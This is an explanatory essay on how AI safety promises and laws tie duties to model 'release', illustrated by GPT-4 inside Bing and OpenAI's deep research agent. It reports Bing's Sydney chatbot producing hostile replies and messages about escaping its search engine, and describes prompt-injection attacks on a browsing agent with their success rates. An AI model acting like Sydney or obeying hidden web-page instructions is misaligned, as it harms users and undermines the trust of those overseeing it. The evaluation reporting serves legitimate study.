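# AI products built on unreleased models, and safety rules tied to model release

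## Models, products and what "release" can mean

AI companies sometimes offer the public a product, such as a chatbot or a research agent, before they release the model it runs on. A model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A product is a model together with its tools, interface, filters and usage limits. Many of the safety promises that AI companies have made, and several laws in Europe and the United States, take effect when a company "releases" or "deploys" a model, or "places it on the market". A company can therefore have paying customers for a product before a duty meant partly to protect them takes effect. Whether this happens depends on which event triggers the duty, and people who write about AI use the words for these events loosely.

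### One training run, many versions

The first stage of making a large model is pretraining, in which developers feed a neural network an enormous quantity of text, often with images and audio, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it has learned broad patterns in the material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers save the weights as they go, and each saved version is called a checkpoint.

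Developers then post-train the model by training it further on worked examples of the behaviour they want (supervised fine-tuning), or by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts (reinforcement learning). They usually alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. Since post-training starts from a saved copy of the weights, a developer can run it many times from the same copy and produce models that behave quite differently.

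Commercial developers rarely show this process, so the best example comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and checkpoints for a family of models. They made nine versions from one pretrained model with 7 billion parameters (roughly, adjustable numbers). The Think version writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers briefly and can call software tools. They also made five "RL-Zero" versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, for mathematics, code, instruction-following and so on, and later added two more under the label 3.1.

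Pretraining the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. Ettinger and colleagues then ran the reinforcement learning for longer and got a stronger model, Olmo 3.1 Think, without repeating the pretraining. The ratio of pretraining to post-training time is probably different for the largest commercial models, since, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have lately drawn more of their gains from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. But the long pretraining run still comes first, and new versions can follow it fairly quickly.

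Versions of one model can also differ in how dangerous they are. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners but kept it off general sale. It also published a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's or product's tests, risks and safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) describes "snapshots" of the model from different points in training and a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Most of the tests in the card used the final snapshot with its safeguards on, but some used the helpful-only version, which gives a better idea of what the model could do if its safeguards failed. A regulator would therefore want to know which version a company means when it says it has tested "the model".

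### Two meanings of "base model"

The term "base model" is ambiguous. Engineers usually use it in a narrow sense, to mean a model that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained, such as Olmo 3 Base. In the broad sense, it means whatever model a product runs on, even if that model has been post-trained.

One table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses both senses of "base model". In the row on pretraining, the base model is the output of that stage. A few rows down, model release means making "the base model" accessible to others, as downloadable weights or through a programming interface. But nearly all models that companies offer through programming interfaces have been post-trained, so the later row makes sense only in the broad sense of the term.

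Suppose a law required a safety report on the release of any "base model". If the term meant a model that has only been pretrained, the law would cover the Allen Institute, which publishes its pretrained weights, but almost no commercial chatbots. If it also meant the model a product runs on, the law would cover the chatbots too, though lawyers could still dispute the release date. "Underlying model" is a safer term for the model a product runs on, and leaves "base model" to mean one that has only been pretrained.

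### How a product can come first

A developer turns a model version into a product by adding other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such a product a "system". An agent is a product that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It needs additional software, called scaffolding, that lets the model plan, browse, run code and keep notes.

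A company can sell a product built on a model without offering the model separately. It can take a version from the middle of development, post-train it for one job such as browsing, and sell it through an interface with filters and a monthly usage cap, while other staff keep working on the version it intends to sell under the model's own name. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), which announced a browsing agent, described the underlying model as a version of "the upcoming OpenAI o3". A company might sell the narrow product first because it has only one kind of task to get right, and because a company short of chips can serve thousands of heavy users before it can serve everyone.

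The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes deployment, which means making a complete system available for its intended use, from release, which means giving others access to the model itself. Under these definitions, a company that launches a product has deployed a system but has not released the underlying model, and it may do so months later or never. The report also counts internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it, so deployment can come well before a product launch.

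A company might add that the model inside its product is different from the one it will release later. Solaiman (2023) offers some support for this, writing in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that fine-tuning and similar methods produce "new models different from their base models". But outsiders are already using the model in the product, whether or not it counts as the same model as the later one. The company can say it has not released that model only if putting a model inside a product never counts as releasing it, which depends on how each rule defines its terms.

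### Forms of access

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, wanted to move away from classing systems as either open or closed. She drew up six levels from systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022: fully closed; staged; hosted, where users reach the model through the developer's own interface; access through a programming interface; downloadable; and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. She treats charging money and selecting users as further choices that a developer makes on top of these levels. Applied to AI companies' products, her scheme gives roughly this order, from least open to most.

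| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | The developer's employees | Everything, including whether outsiders know that the model exists |
| Invited partners | Organisations that the developer picks | Who gets in, and for what purpose |
| A paid tier | Subscribers at one price level | Interface, filters, usage caps, choice of version |
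| An app for everyone | Anyone with an account | The same, but with many more users to watch |
| A programming interface | Software builders, who connect it to their own products | Filters, rate limits, the power to close an account |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Very little once the files are out |

Access for invited partners or a single paid tier is a limited release. General availability means any customer can get access, usually through an app or a programming interface.

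Staged release has no row in the table because it concerns timing. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019 and used the intervals to study possible harms. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened, as Solaiman recounts.

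In describing the fully closed level, she noted that the public may still come into contact with a fully closed system if its developer deploys it in a commercial application. Her description therefore allows for a model that is closed to outside researchers and in commercial use at the same time. She made the point in passing and did not pursue what it would mean for safety duties, but it matters more now than it did in 2023.

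The order in the table is also a poor guide to how many people use a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, meaning whether a developer makes something available, from access, meaning whether people can use it in practice. Access in this sense depends on resources such as chips and money, the technical skill required, and what the model is useful for, including the languages it handles. Anyone may download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B under its licence, but running it at home would take at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 before the servers. Using a model through a chat window requires no such spending and hardly any skill, which lowers the barrier for everyone, including people with bad intentions.

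A paid agent therefore ranks low for openness but can still rank high for reach. Its subscribers cannot inspect or retrain the model, and the company can limit their queries, watch for abuse and close accounts. These controls don't work on weights that people run on their own machines. A paid agent is therefore far safer than a download if the concern is that someone will retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The risk that someone will get dangerous help by asking for it depends more on the number of people asking and the quality of the filters than on the form of release. Solaiman and colleagues also point out that the model behind a hosted interface can change without notice. Subscribers may not know which version is answering on a given day, and a regulator who has to rely on public announcements is not much better placed.

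### Four duties

Discussions of "safety requirements" often treat several duties as one, even though these duties differ in cost, serve different people and can have different deadlines.

Testing for dangerous capabilities means checking, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. There is a case for doing some of this testing before even staff use the model, since an agent with access to a company's own systems can do damage there. For this reason, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, its first such review. The review was much smaller than the full set of tests that came later, so testing may need more than one date.

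A company can test a model thoroughly without publishing the results. Publication helps customers, outside researchers and the public, and it helps customers most if it comes by the time they first use the model. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. This was the first system card it had published for a model without making the model generally available, so a duty to publish at general availability would not have required it.

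Giving a government access means letting its testers use the model itself, perhaps in a version without safeguards. The public need not learn what they find. Government bodies were among the outside groups that tested Mythos Preview, but a company could publish a long card without letting any of them test the model.

Notifying a regulator can mean just sending a letter to report that a model exists or that something has gone wrong, and it need not be tied to a launch. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU AI Office.

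### An invented example with three dates

Suppose a company finishes pretraining a model on day 0, and its staff start using a version of it for real work on day 60. On day 90 the company opens a paid research agent built on the model to 50,000 subscribers, each limited to 100 queries a month, for a total of at most 5 million queries a month. On day 160 it makes the model generally available under its own name. A duty would fall due as follows.

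| Trigger | Day the duty falls due | Use before that day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use | 60 | None outside development and testing |
| First outside access | 90 | 30 days of staff use |
| General availability | 160 | 100 days of staff use and 70 days of the paid agent |

In those 70 days the subscribers could make 15 million queries, if their allowance renews every 30 days (on days 90, 120 and 150) and they use all of it. They would surely use less, but even a tenth of the allowance is 1.5 million queries.

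Each of the four duties could have its own line in this table. A legislator might want the first tests and a notice to the regulator by day 60, government access some time before day 90, and a published report on day 90. Lead times also change the dates. A duty to give the government access 30 days before first outside access falls on day 60. If the 30 days are counted back from general availability instead, the duty falls on day 130, when subscribers have already had the agent for 40 days.

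The company might also drop the model for a successor on day 150. A duty that takes effect only at general availability would then never apply to that model, even though the agent had run on it for two months.

"General availability" is open to interpretation. If anyone who pays can become one of the 50,000, a regulator could argue that the agent became generally available on day 90. The company would answer that only the agent did, not the model. A rule that doesn't specify whether it covers the agent or the model will lead to this dispute. The EU's phrase "placing on the market" raises a similar question.

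There are two arguments for the later date. The first is that the model may change in the meantime. Seventy days is more than seven times as long as all of Olmo 3's post-training took, so the version that goes on general sale on day 160 may differ a good deal from the one inside the agent, and a report from day 90 would not describe it. This seems a better reason to require a second report on day 160 than to skip the one on day 90. The second and better argument is that starting small is itself a precaution, because the company can watch 50,000 people before it has to watch millions. If every duty applies from first outside access, a company gains less by starting small and may prefer to wait and launch to everyone at once. The strength of this argument depends on the duty. Hardly any company would change its launch plans to avoid writing a letter to a regulator, but it might well do so to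 avoid several weeks of outside testing.

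## GPT-4 in Bing and the first promises about public releases, 2022 to 2024

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chat mode to its search engine, Bing, that ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name 35 days later. The order of events matches the invented example with three dates, except that here one company made the model and another offered it to the public, so either could have had a duty to report on it. The White House collected its first promises about model releases in July 2023, and the British and South Korean governments collected more in May 2024. Microsoft and OpenAI made both sets of promises, which raises the question of what these would have required of them if they had existed a little earlier.

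### The test in India

Microsoft began testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020, using what a spokesperson called "earlier models", as Mollman (2023) reported in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a paper on the product's safeguards last updated in April 2023, the company's staff started exploring GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022. Together with OpenAI, they red-teamed the model without extra safeguards, deliberately attacking it to find out what harm it could do.

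On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, complained about the chatbot Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. Gupta had compared Sydney to a robot called Sofia and then threatened to report it, and one of the replies read "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, though they looked much like the ones other users got three months later. Another user wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely". Semafor found that the support employee who answered the posts asked whether this was a Bing issue.

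It isn't certain that Gupta was using GPT-4. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that its Indian tests had involved the model, and later confirmed that they had. This doesn't establish which users got GPT-4 or when. If GPT-4 did write the replies to Gupta, people outside the two companies were using it at least 111 days before its release.

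The test also seems to have broken a rule the companies had set themselves. In 2021 they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) wrote in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, an update for that year's AI safety summit in Britain, that once a model reached certain capability thresholds, the board had to review it before its "first release or downstream deployment". In *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, OpenAI (2023) added that the board approved such deployments "by either party" and that GPT-4 was the first eligible model. The rule is well drafted for a private one because it applies whether the model appears under its own name or inside a product, and whichever of the two companies launches it.

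In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI had advised against the test in India and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi quotes the investigation's central passage, in which an employee took Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing. "It just was kind of completely ignored," said Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher.

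The accounts differ in some details. In the passage that Zvi quotes, Microsoft released "an early version of ChatGPT" without completing a required review, which is somewhat milder than bypassing the board. Madhyamam also writes that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless "leadership" means the directors. But Microsoft has confirmed the main fact, that members of the public in India used GPT-4 in 2022. OpenAI's 2023 account of the board mentions "valuable lessons" from its review of GPT-4 but does not mention India.

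### Thirty-five days in 2023

Microsoft opened the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a "limited release preview". People joined a waiting list and signed in with a Microsoft account. Within days, some users were getting hostile or bizarre replies. In an exchange that reached the front page of The New York Times, the chatbot gave its name as Sydney and produced messages saying it wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with the columnist Kevin Roose.

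Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president for search and AI, blamed very long sessions, which he wrote could "confuse the underlying chat model". Microsoft capped the number of exchanges in a session. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is the usual argument for a limited release, and it is a strong one, since testers can't imagine every conversation. But a limited release only works as a precaution if someone reads the complaints, and Gupta's post had been on Microsoft's own forum since November. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reported that he later acknowledged his team had missed some cases.

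OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of rolling out a chatbot built on the unreleased GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023). The companies' joint board was formally responsible for settling such concerns. Both companies wrote that the board had reviewed GPT-4, but neither account dates the review, so it is unclear whether it came before the February launch.

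OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*), with a system card that described the launch version as "significantly safer than GPT-4-early" in several respects. Microsoft then confirmed that the Bing preview had run on "an early version of this powerful model" for five weeks (Morris, 2023, *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*). The card may therefore not describe the model that Bing's users had been talking to in February. However, the two companies may not have meant the same checkpoint by "early", and Microsoft had put its own safeguards around whichever version it had.

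By 16 March, the "unreleased" model in Bing's preview was also easier to access than the released GPT-4. Nearly anyone could use the preview with virtually no wait, while OpenAI offered GPT-4 to developers and to subscribers who paid $20 a month.

Microsoft's defence is that it had done the safety work, and its paper on Bing supports this in some detail. After the early tests on the model itself, a mixed team of experts ran many rounds of adversarial tests on the product before the preview opened. Microsoft filtered prompts and answers, gave the model search results to base its answers on, and blocked child accounts. To measure harmful output at scale, it used a program to simulate users in conversations and GPT-4 to label the results. It had first refined the labelling instructions until GPT-4 and human labellers largely agreed. However, the paper gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell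 how well any of this worked.

In the paper, Microsoft wrote that it made the new features "publicly available" in the preview, and it dated GPT-4's "public release" to March. In this usage, a product can be public for weeks before the release of the model inside it, which matters for the promises that came later.

### The White House commitments, word by word

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Hogan Lovells, *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks*, 2023). The White House published the text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth commitment, the companies promise to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations, important limitations, effects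 on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The text sets no deadline for the reports and defines none of the terms that determine when one is required.

The scope clause limits the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of models to beat include GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that only matched the best released model would not have to produce a report. A company whose research agent was better than anything else at browsing but ordinary at other tasks might also be exempt, because the agent's model might not count as more powerful "overall".

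A model that beats every released model is presumably significant already, so the word "significant" is either redundant or a second way to avoid the promise. The promise on red-teaming has "major" instead, with no explanation of the difference.

Microsoft called GPT-4's March 2023 release public, although it went to paying subscribers and developers. So charging a fee doesn't make a release private, and a waiting list that anyone can join probably doesn't either. Access for invited partners is harder to classify, and so is a trial on users in one country who don't know they are in it.

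The document uses "release" in two senses. It counts GPT-4 and Claude 2 as "currently released models", although their makers never published the weights, so offering a model as a service must count as release. But in the third commitment, to protect "unreleased model weights" from "unsanctioned release", the word means letting the weight files out. Neither sense settles whether a company that puts a model inside a product has released the model.

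Bing would be covered if the promise extended to systems. The heading of the sixth commitment mentions "model or system capabilities", and the stated reason is that users should understand the AI systems they use, but the promise itself covers only model releases. The fifth commitment, on marking AI-generated images and sound, applies more broadly to "publicly available systems within scope". A lawyer would infer that the drafters deliberately left systems out of the reporting promise, though a short voluntary text may not support such a close reading.

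Each company decides what counts as a "major public release", because the original White House commitments name nobody else to decide. OpenAI at first read the term broadly, counting a model's release inside a product as a release of the model. In October 2023 it called the release of DALL-E 3, an image generator, in ChatGPT its "first major public release of a new model" since signing, and it had published a system card beforehand. Companies could also read the term narrowly, and critics later accused OpenAI and Google of breaking their promises over deep research and the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version for additional companies, kept the limit to "major public releases of new models within scope" in its promise on red-teaming.

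### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which avoids several of these problems. Its paragraphs on assessing risks, setting risk thresholds and deciding whether to go ahead cover systems as well as models, so a company can't escape them by arguing that it launched only a product. The definition of frontier AI includes models and systems that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so equalling them is enough. Under the first paragraph, companies agree to assess risks across the whole life of a model or system, including "before deploying that model or system" and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

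The text doesn't define "deploy" or "system", but the ordinary meanings of these words cover a chatbot in a search engine. It is less clear whether they cover use by a company's own staff. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the text for having "nothing on internal deployment". The text doesn't mention internal deployment explicitly, but a company could choose to read a phrase like "across the AI lifecycle" as including it.

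The Seoul commitments are weaker on publication. Companies had to publish a safety framework, a general document on how they handle severe risks, before the next summit in France. They also promised "public transparency" about how they carry out the commitments. The opening paragraphs affirm some existing good practices, one of which is to "publicly report model or system capabilities", almost the same wording as the White House heading. But the drafters dropped the White House sentence that tied reports to public releases and named no other occasion for them, so no event obliges companies to publish a report on a particular model.

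An exception also lets companies withhold what would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", though they should still share more with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses what that sharing should involve in the early stages. The exception is particularly well suited to a product built on an unreleased model, because the model's existence may itself be a trade secret. Microsoft confirmed that Bing ran on GPT-4 only after OpenAI had announced the model.

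### Would either text have required a report in February 2023?

Read literally, the White House text excludes GPT-4, because its scope clause lists GPT-4 among the models that a new model must outperform. If the clause had been written a few months earlier, in February 2023, GPT-4 in Bing would have been in scope, since it was ahead of anything OpenAI had released and probably of everyone else's models as well. GPT-4 was surely significant, and the Bing preview was public enough to count as a public release.

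The remaining question is what "model release" means. In Microsoft's usage, the February launch released a product, so a duty to report on GPT-4 would have begun on 14 March, the day OpenAI published its card. Under the reading that OpenAI applied to DALL-E 3, the duty would have begun on 7 February. This second reading seems to fit the purpose of the promise better, since Bing's users needed to know the limits of what they were using. But even this reading would not have required a report in February, because the promise has no deadline. OpenAI could have said that a card published 35 days later fulfilled it.

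The preamble to the White House text makes companies responsible for establishing that a product is safe before the public can use it, and for publishing the results of their assessments. Bing was a product, so if this were one of the numbered commitments, Microsoft would have had a fairly clear duty to publish its results around the time of the launch. But the preamble is a statement of principle, and a company could reasonably answer that it had signed only the numbered commitments.

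It is also unclear which company would have owed a report on the model. The White House text does not cover the case of one signatory launching another's model. In its own pledges of July 2023, *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation*, Microsoft (2023) said it would rely on OpenAI's system cards for the OpenAI models it resold through its cloud service, and would itself document applications "such as the new Bing". This works well once a card exists, but in February 2023 OpenAI had not published one for GPT-4 and could say that it hadn't released the model, while Microsoft could say that it hadn't made it.

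A card from OpenAI would not have covered everything that Bing's users needed. Red-teamers who tested GPT-4 before its release found that it could cut some research related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by several hours compared with ordinary search engines, according to OpenAI's October 2023 account. OpenAI was the natural company to publish that finding because it concerned the model itself. But Bing joined GPT-4 to a search engine, and long sessions in Bing turned hostile. Only Microsoft could report on the combination. A sensible rule would have required both companies to publish something in February, but the White House promise didn't clearly require either to do so.

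The Seoul text would have required Microsoft to assess Bing before launching it, which Microsoft says it did. It would also have required OpenAI to assess GPT-4, if supplying a model for another company's launch counts as deploying it. OpenAI had been red-teaming GPT-4 with Microsoft since the previous summer. The text would not have required either company to publish a report on GPT-4 or Bing that month.

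The Seoul text might have made a difference in the Indian test. If Microsoft put GPT-4 before real users while a required review was unfinished, it is doubtful that it had assessed the risks "before deploying". Microsoft could reply that a trial isn't a deployment, or that its red-teaming in the summer was an assessment even without the board's approval. The first paragraph calls only for an assessment, and the text doesn't specify how complete it must be or who must approve it. The joint board's rule was stricter because it required approval, and Microsoft appears to have gone ahead without it.

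## OpenAI's deep research and the late system card, February to April 2025

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI began offering deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes long reports, to subscribers who paid $200 a month for its Pro plan. The agent ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI did not release under its own name until 16 April, 73 days later. Unlike with GPT-4 in Bing, a single company had both trained the model and built the product, and that company had signed the White House and Seoul promises. OpenAI published a system card for deep research on 25 February, when it opened the agent to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. By then Pro subscribers had been using the agent for 23 days, and critics had complained that OpenAI should have given them a card from the start.

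### The launch and the statement

A subscriber gives deep research a question, and the agent searches, reads and sometimes runs short programs for 5 to 30 minutes before it returns a report with citations. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had trained the agent by reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks. The company first offered the agent to Pro subscribers, who could make up to 100 queries a month, and described it as "very compute intensive". OpenAI then widened access over twelve weeks.

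| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Opened deep research to Pro subscribers |
| 3 February | Added a statement on safety testing to the launch post |
| 5 February | Extended access to Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area |
| 25 February | Opened deep research to Plus subscribers and published the system card |
| 15 April | Published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks |
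| 16 April | Released o3 in ChatGPT and through its programming interface, with a system card |
| 24 April | Gave free users 5 queries a month on a lighter version, and raised the Pro limit to 250 |

The original post contained almost nothing on safety. OpenAI wrote that it would monitor the release and conduct "even more rigorous testing". It expected to reach Plus users in about a month if its safety checks went well. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI the previous autumn, wrote that he was sad to see no system card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming". He couldn't tell from the post whether OpenAI had run only automated tests so far, or had done more and would halt the release if a later test gave a High score.

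The next day OpenAI added a statement saying it had tested the early version of o3 that powered the agent, put it through internal reviews and rated it Medium risk. It said it had also tested the extra risks of browsing and added safeguards, and would share the details in a system card "when we widen access to Plus users".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had asked OpenAI for comment and received the same text. OpenAI tested models before even a limited release, according to his *We're in Deep Research* (2025), but thought it had to publish safety information only once a new model reached Plus users, free users or developers using its API. OpenAI therefore tied testing to first outside access, and publication to something close to general availability. The public learned of this general rule from his blog, because OpenAI's own statement contained only the promise about deep research.

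### Was the Pro plan a public release?

Mowshowitz called the missing card "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments. He wrote that anyone could pay the $200, and that anyone who wanted more queries could in practice open more accounts. Brundage, whose posts he quotes, agreed that it was valuable to release in steps and learn from use, but wrote that this didn't mean "anything goes as long as it's 200/month".

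They seem to be right about the word "public". Microsoft had called GPT-4's release public even though subscribers had to pay for it. A price of $200 puts off many more people than $20, but OpenAI did not vet Pro subscribers the way a company vets invited partners.

OpenAI's own conduct makes it hard to argue that the company had launched a product but not yet released the model, and Mowshowitz does not report OpenAI making that argument. OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) 50 days before o3 came out. The card refers to "our publicly launched model" and discusses whether "releasing this model" would endanger the public. OpenAI had treated DALL-E 3 the same way in 2023.

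Another possible defence was the scope clause, which limits the White House promise to models "overall more powerful" than the industry's best, but deep research was probably in scope. OpenAI had advertised a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, against 13.0% for its next best model, o3-mini, and 9.1% for o1. Deep research had an advantage in that comparison because it had a browser and could run code. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, also pointed out that the exam's makers had chosen questions that the models of the time got wrong, so the exam would overstate any later model's improvement. But deep research also beat OpenAI's earlier models at hacking puzzles and many software tasks with its browser switched off.

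Even so, it is hard to show that OpenAI violated the wording of either text. The White House promise sets no deadline, so a system card published 23 days after launch could fulfil it, and OpenAI says it made the assessment that the Seoul text requires. Mowshowitz attributes a promise covering "all new significant model public releases" to both texts, but only the White House text contains that wording. His complaint is strongest as he made it, about the spirit of the promises.

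The Pro plan allowed 100 queries a month of up to 30 minutes each, so one account could get as much as 50 hours of the agent's work a month, at $2 a query. That would be tight for someone who wanted to flood a forum with tailored messages, but ample for someone who wanted help with a single dangerous project. This is presumably why Mowshowitz thought the release "not that limited" with regard to the biggest worries.

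He conceded that there was an important difference between a chat window and a programming interface, and he had some sympathy with the view that the agent was "Mostly Harmless" because it was slow and low-volume. He asked whether it was safe and answered, "I mean, probably. But how would you know?"

The limits are a reason to worry less about launching the agent, but a much weaker reason to withhold the test results. A subscriber who sends an agent to read unfamiliar websites needs to know how easily those sites can mislead it, however few other subscribers there are. OpenAI already had its rating on 3 February and could have published a few pages with little effort.

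The better argument for waiting is that the later card was more accurate. OpenAI wrote that its testing had revealed ways to improve its methods, and that it used the time before the wider release for more human probing and automated tests. But a company can publish a short card first and a fuller one later. In 2026 OpenAI published a card for a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 model family and planned an updated one for general availability. It had also published a card on launch day for deep research's successor, which combined deep research with an agent that operates a web browser. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is dated 17 July, the day the product came out.

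Mowshowitz was more worried about the precedent than about deep research itself. He had the impression that OpenAI had hurried the launch to draw attention away from R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though he stressed that this was unconfirmed. If OpenAI skipped a card under that much pressure, he asked, what would it do when the stakes and the pressure were higher? He also noticed that OpenAI had published a card for o3-mini, a weaker model than the one subscribers were using in deep research, two days before the launch.

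### What the card showed

Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It could deploy a model only if the rating after safeguards was Medium or below. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decided the ratings and gave deep research a Medium in all four categories.

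This was the first time OpenAI had rated any model Medium in cybersecurity. The statement of 3 February contained only the overall rating, so the public learned of the cybersecurity rating from the system card.

The evidence came from more than 100 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. OpenAI reported how many puzzles a model would solve at least once in 12 attempts. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published in April, uses the same measure, which allows a rough comparison.

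| Version | High-school level | College level | Professional level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, browsing off | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| Deep research, browsing on | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| o3 at release, browsing off | 89% | 68% | 59% |

The agent did much better on hacking puzzles with a browser, mostly because the puzzles were public and it often found other people's solutions online. OpenAI removed the attempts in which this had happened and recalculated the success rate for single attempts. It fell from 56.8% to 39% on college-level puzzles and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones. After this correction, the difference between success rates with and without browsing was within the margin of error.

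Even with browsing off, deep research scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the college-level puzzles, so the skill came from the model and not from the browser. Anyone who read the card in February could have guessed that o3 would be at least as good. OpenAI cautioned that real attacks are harder than puzzles, in which the player knows that a flaw exists and gets a hint about where to start. It concluded that the model posed no significant risk to the general public.

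The biology results were closer to the limit. OpenAI found that deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which counted as Medium. It said several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would count as High, and that it expected models to cross this threshold "in the near future".

The individual scores are mixed. Deep research correctly answered 27% or 28% of 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, while the median among 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%. On multiple-choice questions about knowledge usually gained only by working in the field, it scored up to 72%, above the cutoff for the top fifth of experts (63%) but below the experts' consensus answers (80%). Outside biosecurity specialists tested a version without the launch safeguards and found it clearly better than o1 at connecting scattered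 knowledge, but it gave them no idea that was both novel and feasible. A second group judged that it would not fully enable an average novice.

Subscribers had a more immediate reason to want the results on prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page obeys them instead of its user. The attacker might make the agent recommend a particular product or leak a password the user had typed in. OpenAI tried five text attacks and five that included images, before and after adding its safeguards.

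| Type of attack | Success before safeguards | Success after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, about 200 trials each | 1.5% to 4.0% | 0% for four attacks, 0.5% for one |
| With images, 27 to 39 trials each | 5.4% to 18.5% | 0% for four attacks, 2.6% for one |

These are large improvements, though the image tests were small. An attack that fails in all 32 trials could still have a true success rate as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI expected real attacks to be more sophisticated than its tests, so it also stopped the agent from constructing its own web addresses, to prevent a hijacked agent from leaking a password by including it in one.

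The system card covers risks of the product as well as the model, information that Bing's users lacked in 2023. For example, an outside tester used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. On 55 hand-written requests for personal data, the agent followed OpenAI's privacy policy 69% of the time without safeguards and 96% with them. The increase was partly due to a blocklist that OpenAI had added outside the model.

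### Which versions OpenAI tested, and what "lower bound" means

For the risk ratings, OpenAI tested the version of deep research it launched and a version used only for research, which had different post-training and lacked the extra safety training. In many of the tests, OpenAI ran each version both with and without browsing.

Testing only the launched version would have been misleading, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that can't answer. On long questions about making biological weapons, the launched version refused reliably and scored 0% on the physical steps. The research version, with browsing off, scored above 20% in every category.

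OpenAI wrote that readers should treat all these evaluations as "a lower bound for potential capabilities". Testers have limited time, and others may get more out of the model with better prompts, further training, longer runs or different software around it. The warning is sensible, especially here, since OpenAI was still developing the model. But where the agent looked up the answers, the score overstates its skill, so "lower bound" fits the tests with browsing off better than those with it on.

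OpenAI calculated the error margins from the variation between repeated attempts at the same problems, so they do not reflect how much the results might have varied with other problems.

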